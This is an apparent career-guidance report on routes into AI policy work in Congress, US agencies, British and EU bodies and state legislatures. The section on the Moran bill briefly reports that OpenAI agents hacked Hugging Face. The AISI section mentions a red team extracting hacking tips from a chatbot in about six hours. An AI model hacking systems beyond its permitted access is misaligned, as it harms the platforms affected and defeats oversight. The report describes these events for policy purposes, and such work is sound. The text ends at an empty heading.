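FAI trains people who already have jobs in government. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which teaches mid-career staff from Congress and the administration about AI policy. FAI also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. This training reaches people who know how to pass a bill and whose bosses already trust them, but it will not get an outsider into Congress. Somebody who wants more AI expertise in Congress quickly may gain more from training existing staff than from adding another newcomer with a doctorate.

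| Programme | Who it is for | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | For Congress, people with a PhD or about three years' experience | Training, help finding a host and a year's salary, with a possible second year | Most fellows start about six months after a new Congress does |
| TechCongress | Technologists from the public and private sectors | A year in a congressional office of either party | Only 16 fellows in 2026 |
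| AAAS fellowships | Scientists, usually with a doctorate | Typically a year in a congressional office | Excludes most people without a doctorate |
| FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship | Mid-career conservative staff | Training in AI policy | Participants need a government job already |

New fellows spend much of their first months shadowing colleagues and doing research, and get more responsibility once the office trusts them. Some never reach that point, because they are a poor fit or because nobody trains them properly. A one-year placement may therefore include only about six months of real influence. A Horizon fellow who arrives in the summer of 2027 will probably miss the House committee's work on that year's defence bill and might not be fully useful until 2028, an election year. The second year is more valuable than the first, so a fellow who is offered one has good reason to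 consider staying.

When the outside funding ends, the office doesn't have to keep the fellow and may not be able to pay them. Some fellows find another congressional job, and others move to an agency, a think tank or a nonprofit. Houed went to the Commerce Department to work on AI policy. Horizon says more than 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy or government, but that figure doesn't show how many stayed in Congress.

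### A House aide for AI alone

In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced plans to recruit a fellow who would work only on AI. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first time a House member has directly recruited someone to their personal staff for AI alone. The fellow will join the office for the Congress that begins in January and work alongside the legislative assistant who already handles AI. Candidates can have a background in AI, policy research or national security.

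Moran was already one of the House Republicans most active on AI safety. In June he introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, about a month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He also co-sponsored a bill that would make leading AI companies stay able to shut down or slow their models.

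The fellow probably won't change Moran's mind about much, since Moran already cares about the subject. But Moran still has many decisions to make about which bills to introduce and how to word them, and an aide influences these decisions most. He told Irwin he was looking at a proposal by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, that combines parts of the reporting and shutdown bills. A specialist could compare the definitions in the three texts and tell him what each would miss.

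His committees are a bigger obstacle. Moran sits on the Ethics Committee, the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, and a select committee on China that has technology staff but cannot send bills to the House floor. The fellow will have to persuade aides on other committees to take up Moran's ideas, and from January Democrats will run those committees. Irwin reports that other members are likely to make similar hires. If they do, some of those jobs will be better placed than this one.

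### What the Democratic victory does to jobs

The majority party hires most committee staff, so the November 2026 election will transfer many of the best policy jobs in Congress from Republicans to Democrats. In the House, each committee's chair sets the terms of employment for majority staff, and the senior minority member sets them for minority staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Committees, 2006-2016* notes that a change in committee leadership can end staff jobs abruptly.

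This winter should be an unusually good time for Democratic aides to change jobs. New committee chairs need specialists and will hire many of them from members' offices, which will then have to replace them. Newly elected Democrats also have entire offices to staff. There were many Democratic openings in early 2021, when the party took control of the Senate and White House. An applicant who would have had to start as a legislative correspondent last year might get a legislative assistant job now, but only if they apply before the new offices fill up.

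Republican aides face the reverse. Committee staff who lose their jobs will compete with aides to members who lost or didn't run again. In April, Brookings (2026) counted 56 members stepping down, the most in over three decades, and most of them were Republicans. The remaining committee jobs may also pay less. In 2025, when Democrats were in the minority, House aides with the title "minority professional staff member" earned a median of about $103,700, roughly $26,000 less than those called "professional staff member". The comparison is imprecise because some minority staff may use the shorter title.

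Republicans with technical expertise are in a better position than other Republicans. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at FAI, says there is "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right." Aides often come to him because their boss has told them to do something about AI, without further instructions. FAI trains conservative staff, so Hammond has a reason to emphasise the shortage, but Moran's search for a specialist suggests that at least one Republican office agrees with him. A Republican who understands how developers test their models will find fewer vacancies than a Democrat, but will also compete with fewer people who have the same knowledge.

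It would be a mistake to choose a party because of this election. The House could change hands again in two years, while an aide's party label may last a whole career. Republicans also still matter, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto the ones that pass. If everyone who cares about AI safety went to work for Democrats because the jobs were there, none of them would be working for the Republicans whose votes an AI law needs. Conservatives who share the concern are therefore especially valuable in Republican offices. A liberal who pretended to be conservative would have to keep it up for years and would deserve to be distrusted if found out.

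### Who stays and who leaves

The Partnership for Public Service's *Serving the People* notes that congressional aides work long hours. When Congress is in session, they often work 50 to 60 hours a week, and sometimes late into the night before a deadline. The job suits people who enjoy making quick judgements with incomplete information and can cooperate with colleagues they dislike. Someone who wants to spend a month on one technical question would be happier at a think tank or in a specialist team at a federal agency.

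Houed found that power in Congress depends more on party leadership, committee seats and length of service than on "whether or not you have good ideas." She had expected the loudest politicians to be the powerful ones. An expert who expects a good argument to win will find Congress frustrating. Schonander left with more appreciation for the people who write laws, and says the year gave him a passion more than a skill.

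Others have left because of their colleagues. One aide who had gone to Congress to do good quit after finding too many of the people there cutthroat and self-important, though the experience helped the aide get a great job elsewhere. David Tennent, who left in 2022, worked in one office for two years without asking for a raise, then saw salary data showing he could have earned a lot more. Omar Awan stayed for more than two decades. Awan and Tennent now run businesses that help aides compare jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but the House payroll figures they use are public.

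A candidate should check those figures before accepting an offer. An office where nobody lasts a year probably has a bad boss, and LegiStorm reports that the House office with the highest turnover had five times the House average. Aides have little protection from such a boss. Roll Call reports that staff privately describe an imbalance of power and that the House Ethics Committee rarely acts on bad behaviour. Because a first job is mostly a way to get a second, a supportive boss whose committees barely touch AI can be a better choice than a hostile one with the ideal portfolio.

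### Rules after leaving

LegiStorm counted 866 members and staff who moved from Congress to lobbying in 2025, a record and 60% more than the year before. Furnas and LaPira found in *Congressional Brain Drain* that about half the staff who planned to move to the private sector wanted to become lobbyists. An aide who leaves for an AI safety group may also want to lobby, and the same restrictions apply.

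In the House, restrictions on staff after they leave depend on salary. The House Ethics Committee's *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Staff* (2024) describes a one-year ban for staff who earned at an annual rate of at least $130,500 for two months or more of their final year. During the ban, they may not contact on someone else's behalf any congressional office that employed them in that final year, even if the contact would not normally count as lobbying. Breaking the ban is a federal crime. The threshold is 75% of a member's salary, which has not risen since 2024, and a temporary raise can take an aide over it.

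Most House aides below that level face no such ban. A legislative assistant on the median salary could lobby the same office right after leaving it. So could a legislative director on the median salary for that job, which is just below the threshold.

The Senate is stricter. Everyone who leaves faces some restriction, according to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026). The committee's *Post-Employment Restrictions Quick Reference* (2020) states that lower-paid aides in a personal office may not lobby that office for a year, and that those with substantial committee duties face a further limit. Staff who earn $130,500 or more may not lobby anyone in the Senate for a year, according to State and Federal Communications (2023), a firm that advises on lobbying rules. A typical Senate legislative director who joined an AI safety group would therefore have to leave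 its Senate lobbying to colleagues for the first year.

Some rules apply before the aide leaves. House staff above the salary threshold must notify the Ethics Committee within three business days of starting serious job negotiations, though sending a CV doesn't count. They must also stay out of official business that creates a conflict of interest with the future employer. The committee gives the example of a senior aide who accepts a job with an interest group but stays three months to train a successor. The group asks her to help its lobbyist get a meeting with her boss about a bill. She has to refuse, and would also have to refuse if the group were a charity working on AI safety.

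## How do people gain influence in the US executive branch, and how secure is it?

If a congressional aide gets an AI testing requirement into law, civil servants will design the tests, and most of their choices never come before a legislator. 80,000 Hours also describes civil servants as staying through presidential transitions, which would give them time to build influence, but their tenure has become much less certain since January 2025.

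### What civil servants decide

Officials write rules, as the Treasury is now doing for investment in Chinese AI. They also set the terms on which the government buys software. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, has an agreement with the government's AI testing center to evaluate models during procurement, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A developer whose model does poorly could lose federal customers.

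The Commerce Department has more direct power because it controls exports. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models at the time. Intelligence analysts can't give orders like that, but if they estimate that China is close to overtaking American developers, an administration that believes them may accept more risk to stay ahead.

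Career officials also influence decisions they don't make themselves. A political appointee with little time normally chooses from a short memo of options, and a civil servant has usually decided which options to include. Straight Arrow describes three responses to Chinese AI models that officials considered: restricting the companies' software, issuing a public security warning, and making American firms that host the models liable for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation won the argument, and none of the three went ahead. An appointee might have accepted a milder fourth option, but only if someone had proposed it in writing.

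### How the government tests an AI model

The Commerce Department's AI testing center shows how much discretion officials can have. It is part of NIST, the department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI).

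The Center for AI Standards and Innovation can't demand a model, so it needs developers to sign voluntary agreements. In 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That June, Trump told agencies to ask leading developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release (Reuters, *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position*, 2026), but developers can still refuse.

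Staff then decide what to test for. Their official remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They have to turn each risk into tasks they can score. For hacking, they might ask a model to find a flaw in a program, then write code that exploits it, then combine several such steps without help.

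They also choose how many attempts the model gets, what tools it can use, whether a human expert can help, and whether a person or another model grades the answers. A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed on its hundredth, so these choices can determine whether the government concludes that a model is dangerous.

Finally, somebody has to explain the scores to people who can act on them. A NIST job notice for a cyber specialist at the center lists writing risk briefings for senior leaders across the government. The center can also warn the developer, publish a report or turn its findings into industry guidelines.

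An official who worries about losing control of AI has some room to work on the problem at the center. Since the AI break-ins of summer 2026, it is easier to argue that loss of control is a demonstrable risk, and the center has published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. But the job may also involve work the official would dislike, such as opposing another country's AI safety law, because the center's remit includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

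### Ways into an agency

| Route | How it works | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive hiring | The agency advertises publicly, ranks applicants and gives preference to veterans | Permanent, after a probationary period |
| Direct hire | An agency short of candidates can skip the ranking and the preference for veterans | Permanent or fixed-term |
| Term appointment | The agency hires for a project or temporary need | Up to four years |
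| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | A university, state government or eligible nonprofit lends an employee, and the two sides agree who pays | Up to two years, renewable for two more |
| Fellowship | A programme such as Horizon or the Presidential Innovation Fellows selects people and helps place them | One or two years |
| Political appointment | The White House chooses someone, nearly always from the president's side | Until the president or the administration goes, and often less |

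Competitive hiring is slow, and applicants often wait months for any reply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, took about 103 days on average to fill its most critical jobs in fiscal year 2024, according to a summary published alongside DiMolfetta's *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (2026). GAO is part of the legislative branch, so this figure is only a rough guide to hiring times at executive agencies.

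In December 2025 the testing center advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* gave candidates 25 days to apply, required US citizenship and limited résumés to two pages. The salary is good by Washington standards but not by those of AI companies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a House committee that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

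NIST has used direct hire for cyber and biology specialists at the center, but not for beginners. The cyber post requires at least a year's experience of work such as writing exploits, at a level equivalent to the middle of the federal pay scale. Applicants must also already hold a top secret clearance. An agency or contractor has to sponsor anyone seeking a clearance, and the process takes from months to more than a year, according to 80,000 Hours. Illegal drug use or worrying foreign ties can make a clearance harder to get.

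The job can therefore go to a hacker from an intelligence agency but not to a more skilled one from a technology company who lacks a clearance. Anyone who hopes to do classified work on AI later has good reason to accept an earlier job that comes with a clearance, even if it has little to do with AI. Other jobs at the center may not require one, since its role is to lead unclassified evaluations.

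An exchange under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act suits academics who don't want to resign, because the university can remain their employer. Nonprofits qualify only if they mainly do certain kinds of research, education or advisory work, and the employee must have worked there for at least 90 days, so an advocacy group can't hire an expert and immediately lend that person to the Commerce Department. CAISI has also offered guest researcher posts, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

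80,000 Hours generally considers political appointees' jobs more influential than those of career civil servants, because appointees can set an agency's direction rather than just carry it out. Past donations to the other party can rule out a candidate for appointment. Few people begin a policy career in the White House. Under Biden, 41% of its mid-level and senior staff had Ivy League degrees.

Officials generally can't take part in decisions that affect their own finances, however they entered government. Someone who joins from an AI company and owns shares in it may have to sell them or stay out of the decisions they came to influence. The center's cyber specialist must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting.

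### How outsiders build relationships with officials

Agencies regularly ask the public for help, which makes a first contact easier than it is in Congress. In early 2026 the testing center requested comments on draft advice about using automated benchmarks to evaluate language models (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Princeton researchers responded with findings from their own work on how reliably AI agents perform (Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). An official revising the draft could use such evidence immediately.

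The center is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on how to measure "uplift", meaning how much AI helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. An AI safety group that has run uplift experiments could submit its data and describe what went wrong with its first attempt.

Large numbers of comments are much less persuasive. When the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, proposed making some career staff easier to dismiss, it received more than 40,000 comments in 45 days. About 94% opposed the plan, but OPM adopted it, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026).

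Working with officials on a technical problem probably builds more trust than submitting a comment. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has signed a research agreement with the center, and NIST runs a consortium with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. Officials also meet outside experts on the committees of private standards bodies, where company engineers often do much of the drafting. The work is slow and technical, but someone who keeps attending and volunteers to write drafts can influence a standard that companies later treat as normal practice.

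Officials can't share classified information or companies' trade secrets with these contacts, and they generally can't discuss a pending export licence, competing bids for a contract or internal advice on an undecided policy. An outsider who asks what a test of an unreleased model found will get no answer and may look naive. It is better to ask which measurement problem the team is stuck on, then come back with something useful.

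### The cuts of 2025

Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), said in August 2025 that he expected the government to lose about 300,000 workers that year, most of them voluntarily. Recent hires were among the first to go. The government fired about 25,000 probationary workers shortly after Trump took office, most of whom were new to their jobs and had few rights of appeal. A court found that OPM had acted wrongfully. Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* reports that the government was still fighting that ruling in August 2026 and argued that the workers were "simply out of luck".

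There is no reliable public count of how many AI specialists left. They were probably at more risk of dismissal than most federal employees, because people the Biden administration recruited for AI work in its last year would usually still have been on probation.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose work includes AI threats to power grids and communications, shrank from about 3,300 employees to 2,389 during 2025. But in June 2026 the homeland security secretary said the department wanted to recruit about 600 people for the agency over roughly a year, even though the latest budget proposal would have cut nearly 900 more posts, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*.

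The best-documented case is the Institute of Education Sciences, the Education Department's research arm, which went from 192 employees to 22 in a year. Lieberman (2026) reports in *Trump Decimated Federal Education Research Without a Strategy, New Report Shows* that department staff had listed 166 employees whose work included legally required functions, but the department cut most of the workforce anyway. When a court asked for the reasoning, the only document the government could produce from the time was an organisation chart with the dismissed staff highlighted in red. Judge Stephanie Gallagher called this record "paper-thin" but ruled in November 2026 that the court had no authority to reverse the cuts.

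Other workers got their jobs back. During the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, about 4,200 employees at seven agencies, including the Commerce Department, received layoff notices. A judge in California blocked the layoffs. In September 2026 the unions won a settlement that ended the government's blanket permission for layoffs during shutdowns, according to *'Working People Won'* on the progressive news site Common Dreams. An agency must give the unions 30 days' notice before restoring that permission.

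### Weaker protection for policy jobs

Trump's first administration created a job category called Schedule F to make policy staff easier to fire, and Biden abolished it in 2021. Its successor, Schedule Policy/Career, took effect in 2026. OPM estimated that it would eventually cover about 50,000 career employees in "policy-influencing" jobs. On 3 June Trump moved the first group of nearly 8,000 into it (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*).

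Most career employees have a right to advance notice before being fired for poor work, and they often get a chance to improve. They can also appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment cases. Reclassified employees lose these protections. Federal News Network's *OPM details changes for federal employees in Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that an agency can now dismiss them in a single step. They can still sue over discrimination or retaliation, but they can't challenge the reclassification. If they complain that their agency punished them for whistleblowing, that same agency will investigate.

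Kupor argues that some officials resist or delay a president's policies because they know nothing will happen to them. OPM says the rule forbids political discrimination and mass layoffs. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, thinks the administration could use it to replace experts with loyal supporters, according to FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule*. Kupor is right that an unelected official, including one who cares about AI safety, shouldn't be able to block a lawful policy. But employees have to trust the people they need protection from, because OPM and the agencies will enforce the rule's safeguards themselves.

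The category covers the jobs that someone seeking influence would want. A scientist who writes memos laying out options may lose job protections that a colleague who only runs tests may keep.

The category is also likely to grow. In August 2026, the State Department was looking for more posts to reclassify (Heckman 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). By then, agencies had begun to advertise vacancies as already in the category or due to be moved into it (Wagner 2026, *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*). Lawsuits against the rule were pending in June.

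The administration has also fired career employees without reclassifying them, arguing that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, overrides civil service law. Judge Jesse Furman rejected that argument in October 2026 (Wagner, 2026). In early December, another judge let a fired immigration judge's lawsuit proceed, according to Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026).

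Hiring also became more political, with more than 70,000 federal job notices including an essay question about how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders and priorities. Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications* reports that a court in Massachusetts blocked the question because it probably violated applicants' right to free speech. The judge did not stop agencies from using the answers they already had.

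### The testing center's record

CAISI lost three heads in about a year, by Straight Arrow's count. Collin Burns lasted four days in April 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the *Washington Post* reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over and resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

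Experience at a leading AI company is among the best preparation for testing its models, but Burns's removal shows that it can also disqualify someone if the company falls out with the president.

The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that by November the center still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear the center will therefore alter or withhold findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and money. An unpublished finding can still change a president's mind, but if the president ignores a warning, Congress and the public may never learn of it.

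The center is still working. It published its draft advice on measuring uplift under its new name, and it has kept recruiting. But it gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the center into law and provide $20 million a year. It passed the House science committee unanimously. Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million, and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported that amount. If the bill does not pass by January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. A law would make the center harder to abolish, but it might not protect the staff, just as it did not at the Institute of Education Sciences.

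While cutting other staff, the government has kept hiring technical experts, though often for limited periods. In December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists for roughly two years each. Kratsios wants the testing center to attract people for "tours of duty". The center's cyber specialist may have to serve a trial year, after which NIST must dismiss them unless somebody certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest.

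### Do career posts still outlast elections?

Career officials still tend to stay in government longer than political appointees. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, left at the end of June 2026, about a year and a half into Trump's term. *Trump appointees confirmed by the Senate are exiting their jobs* (Newhouse 2026) reports that Senate-confirmed appointees have been leaving in record numbers. Even after 2025, the great majority of the civil service remained in place.

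That average understates the risk for AI policy staff. The people most at risk in this record were recent hires, those in policy jobs, and those in small expert offices that the White House had reason to care about. An ambitious AI specialist could easily fit all three descriptions. Specialists who keep their jobs may still lose influence. For example, the center's researchers could keep testing models after the public reports stopped.

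Courts have helped many dismissed workers, but slowly. Those who lost their jobs in early 2025 were still in litigation 18 months later, which is a long time for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years. A future president could restore the old protections, as Biden did, or keep the new powers and use them against people hired under Trump. Reclassified officials therefore now face some of the same risk at each election as appointees do.

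This strengthens 80,000 Hours' advice against starting in a junior civil service job, because waiting for promotion is worthwhile only if the employee can count on staying. A safer plan is to expect to stay one to four years and choose a post that offers important work from the start. Despite its troubles, the testing center still offers such work to someone who can already evaluate models. An exchange from a university looks especially sensible, because a researcher whose government post ends early can return to their university job.

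## Are London, Brussels or a US state better places to start?

Washington has more power over American AI companies than any other government, but the European Union can fine them, US states can make them publish safety plans, and Britain tests their most capable models before release with the companies' consent. A newcomer may also get a useful job faster in one of these places.

| Place | What it can do about AI developers | Fastest useful job for a newcomer | Main limitation |
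|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Test models before release and advise other governments | Technical post at the AI Security Institute | Developers can refuse to cooperate |
| European Union | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines | Contract post at the AI Office, or assistant to a member of the European Parliament | Nearly all jobs require EU citizenship |
| US state | Pass laws that bind developers | Aide to a legislator who works on AI | Congress can override state laws |

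### The people around a British minister

The British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so ministers settle most policy before a bill reaches Parliament. ControlAI won over more than 100 parliamentarians, and the government still refused to back a ban on superintelligence.

Special advisers are political appointees who give ministers the party-political advice that civil servants can't. A record 159 were in post in March 2026, 54 of them working for the prime minister, according to the Institute for Government's *Special advisers*. They aren't allowed to exercise legal powers or manage public money, but some have more influence in a department than its junior ministers because the minister in charge picked them personally.

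Departments don't normally advertise adviser jobs. Some advisers have worked for the party, and ministers find others by word of mouth, so knowledge of AI is unlikely to be enough to get one. Advisers also lose their jobs when their minister does. When Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, Starmer's advisers had to find another minister who wanted them or leave, usually with three to six months' pay.

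Civil servants in a minister's private office have steadier jobs, because they normally stay when the minister changes. A cabinet minister's office typically has between five and 18 staff, who manage the diary and the daily flow of papers. They summarise other officials' advice, decide which documents the minister sees first and often add their own views, according to the Institute for Government's *Ministers' private offices*. Senior officials appoint them. Experience elsewhere in the department helps, so this is more likely to be a second civil service job than a first.

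Many graduates try to start through the Fast Stream, the civil service's scheme for future leaders. *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2025) reports that 754 of 72,691 applicants (1%) were recommended for appointment in 2025. In cyber security, 12 of 7,386 were. Participants typically take about four years to reach Grade 7, a middle-management grade, according to the Institute for Government's *The Civil Service Fast Stream*. Joining has recently become harder for experienced outsiders too. Hannah Keenan of the Institute for Government says in Civil Service World's *Civil service appointments down by 38%* that the number of people joining from outside fell more in 2024–25 than in any year for over a decade.

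An ordinary civil service career can still lead to work on AI. Nate Burnikell worked on two urgent government projects, the COVID-19 taskforce and the scheme for Ukrainian refugees. He then became head of safety in the unit that turned into the AI Security Institute, where he is now chief strategy officer, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*.

### The AI Security Institute

Technical specialists can get into the British government much faster through the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in 2023. It tests whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and studies how to keep AI systems under control.

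The AI Security Institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its advertisement for a new director. Its *About* page gives its budget as £66 million a year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised it another £120 million in October.

The AI Security Institute can exceed normal civil service pay limits to hire technical staff. Its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for researchers and engineers, lists most offers as between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top level, the £145,000 consists of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 "technical allowance". A senior researcher can therefore earn more than the director's minimum salary of £100,000. AI companies pay far more, and The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many staff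 gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join the institute.

The institute also needed permission to hire quickly, because AI specialists are used to starting a job about a week after applying. British law normally requires open competition for civil service jobs, but the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, can allow exceptions. Its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how, from 2024, the Commission let the institute fill a small number of specialist roles without open competition. Candidates still had to pass technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report whom it hired. The Commission later raised the number of roles.

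Nationality matters less here than in most governments. The AI Security Institute can hire technical staff from almost any country and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service rules, for example by being Commonwealth citizens or permanent residents. Some jobs also require security vetting, which usually means at least two years' recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest level. A newly arrived American can test models but may have to wait for the most sensitive work.

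Xander Davies, an American who joined the UK AI Security Institute after Harvard, was leading its team that attacks models' safeguards at 25. In the spring of 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. It passes such findings to the companies to fix. Few 25-year-olds in Congress or a British ministry have comparable responsibility, though presumably most of Davies's colleagues don't either.

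The AI Security Institute has the prime minister's attention. Its directors briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). On 30 November Burnham repeated to a parliamentary committee their highly uncertain conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The same day he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so the letter may not have been the only reason he acted.

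Personal access also helped. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September, when she moved to part-time advisory roles, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

A British prime minister has limited power over AI, however. The institute has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they train their models. Donald Trump has dismissed the idea of international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and the main American developers answer to his government. The institute probably has the most influence through its technical work. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's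 Mythos model, and security experts widely cited the findings it published six days after the announcement.

### The AI Office and the European Parliament

The European Union can legally force a developer to act. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes or take the model off the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

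Staff at the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, judge whether a company's risk assessment is good enough and decide what to ask next. An official who knows how developers run their tests could notice that a company had tried too few attacks on its own safeguards, and the company would have to answer.

The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. This gap matters for the risk of losing control of AI. A developer could also avoid the Act by keeping its best model out of Europe.

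The AI Office hires many of its specialists on contracts, which in the Commission can last up to six years in total. Getting a contract is quicker than becoming a permanent official, which requires passing an EU-wide competition that can take a year or more. Contract staff must normally be EU citizens with thorough knowledge of one EU language and working knowledge of another. Most British and American specialists can therefore only help from outside, as the French think tank CeSIA does by working with the AI Office on tests for harmful manipulation.

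Members of the European Parliament choose their own assistants, so someone with the right languages and party ties can get that job without a competition. The contract ends with the parliamentary term at the latest, which for the current term is 2029. Assistants have most influence when their member is negotiating a law, because they draft amendments and work out the wording with other members' staff. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and Parliament and the national governments added them later. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German member Axel Voss, took part in the negotiations and became one of the best-known experts on the law.

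But only the Commission can propose EU laws, so an assistant may wait years for the next important AI bill. Now that the main law is in force, the AI Office looks like the better place to work.

### Three authors of state AI laws

Legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, according to Transformer, and most legislatures have few staff who can assess them. Members of New Hampshire's House have no personal staff, and Colorado's legislature meets for only 120 days a year. As in Congress, thin staffing helps lobbyists, but it also gives more influence to the one legislator or aide who has studied AI. Even as an unpaid intern, Zelizer won co-sponsors for bills.

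Scott Wiener had been in the California Senate for about seven years when he introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its official sponsors, which in California are outside groups that help write a bill and campaign for it. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended more transparency, and Wiener used their work to write a narrower bill that makes large developers publish their safety plans. Newsom signed it in 2025.

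Alex Bores has a graduate degree in computer science and worked for the data company Palantir before winning a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which, like California's law, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

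Manny Rutinel joined Colorado's House in 2023, when a party committee chose him to fill a vacancy. About seven months later, the legislature passed one of the first broad state AI laws, and Rutinel was one of its three main sponsors. The law covered discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, rather than catastrophic risk, and the legislature later postponed it.

Rutinel's case is the most encouraging for a newcomer, but all three legislators are well known because their bills became law. Most legislators who wrote other bills will have achieved much less. Governors also weakened or blocked the two bills on catastrophic risk, so a governor's aide may influence the final text as much as the legislator who wrote the bill.

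A state AI law can have effects well beyond the state, because a developer is unlikely to write one safety plan for Californians and another for everyone else. But the law may not last, since Congress can override state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

### Running for office

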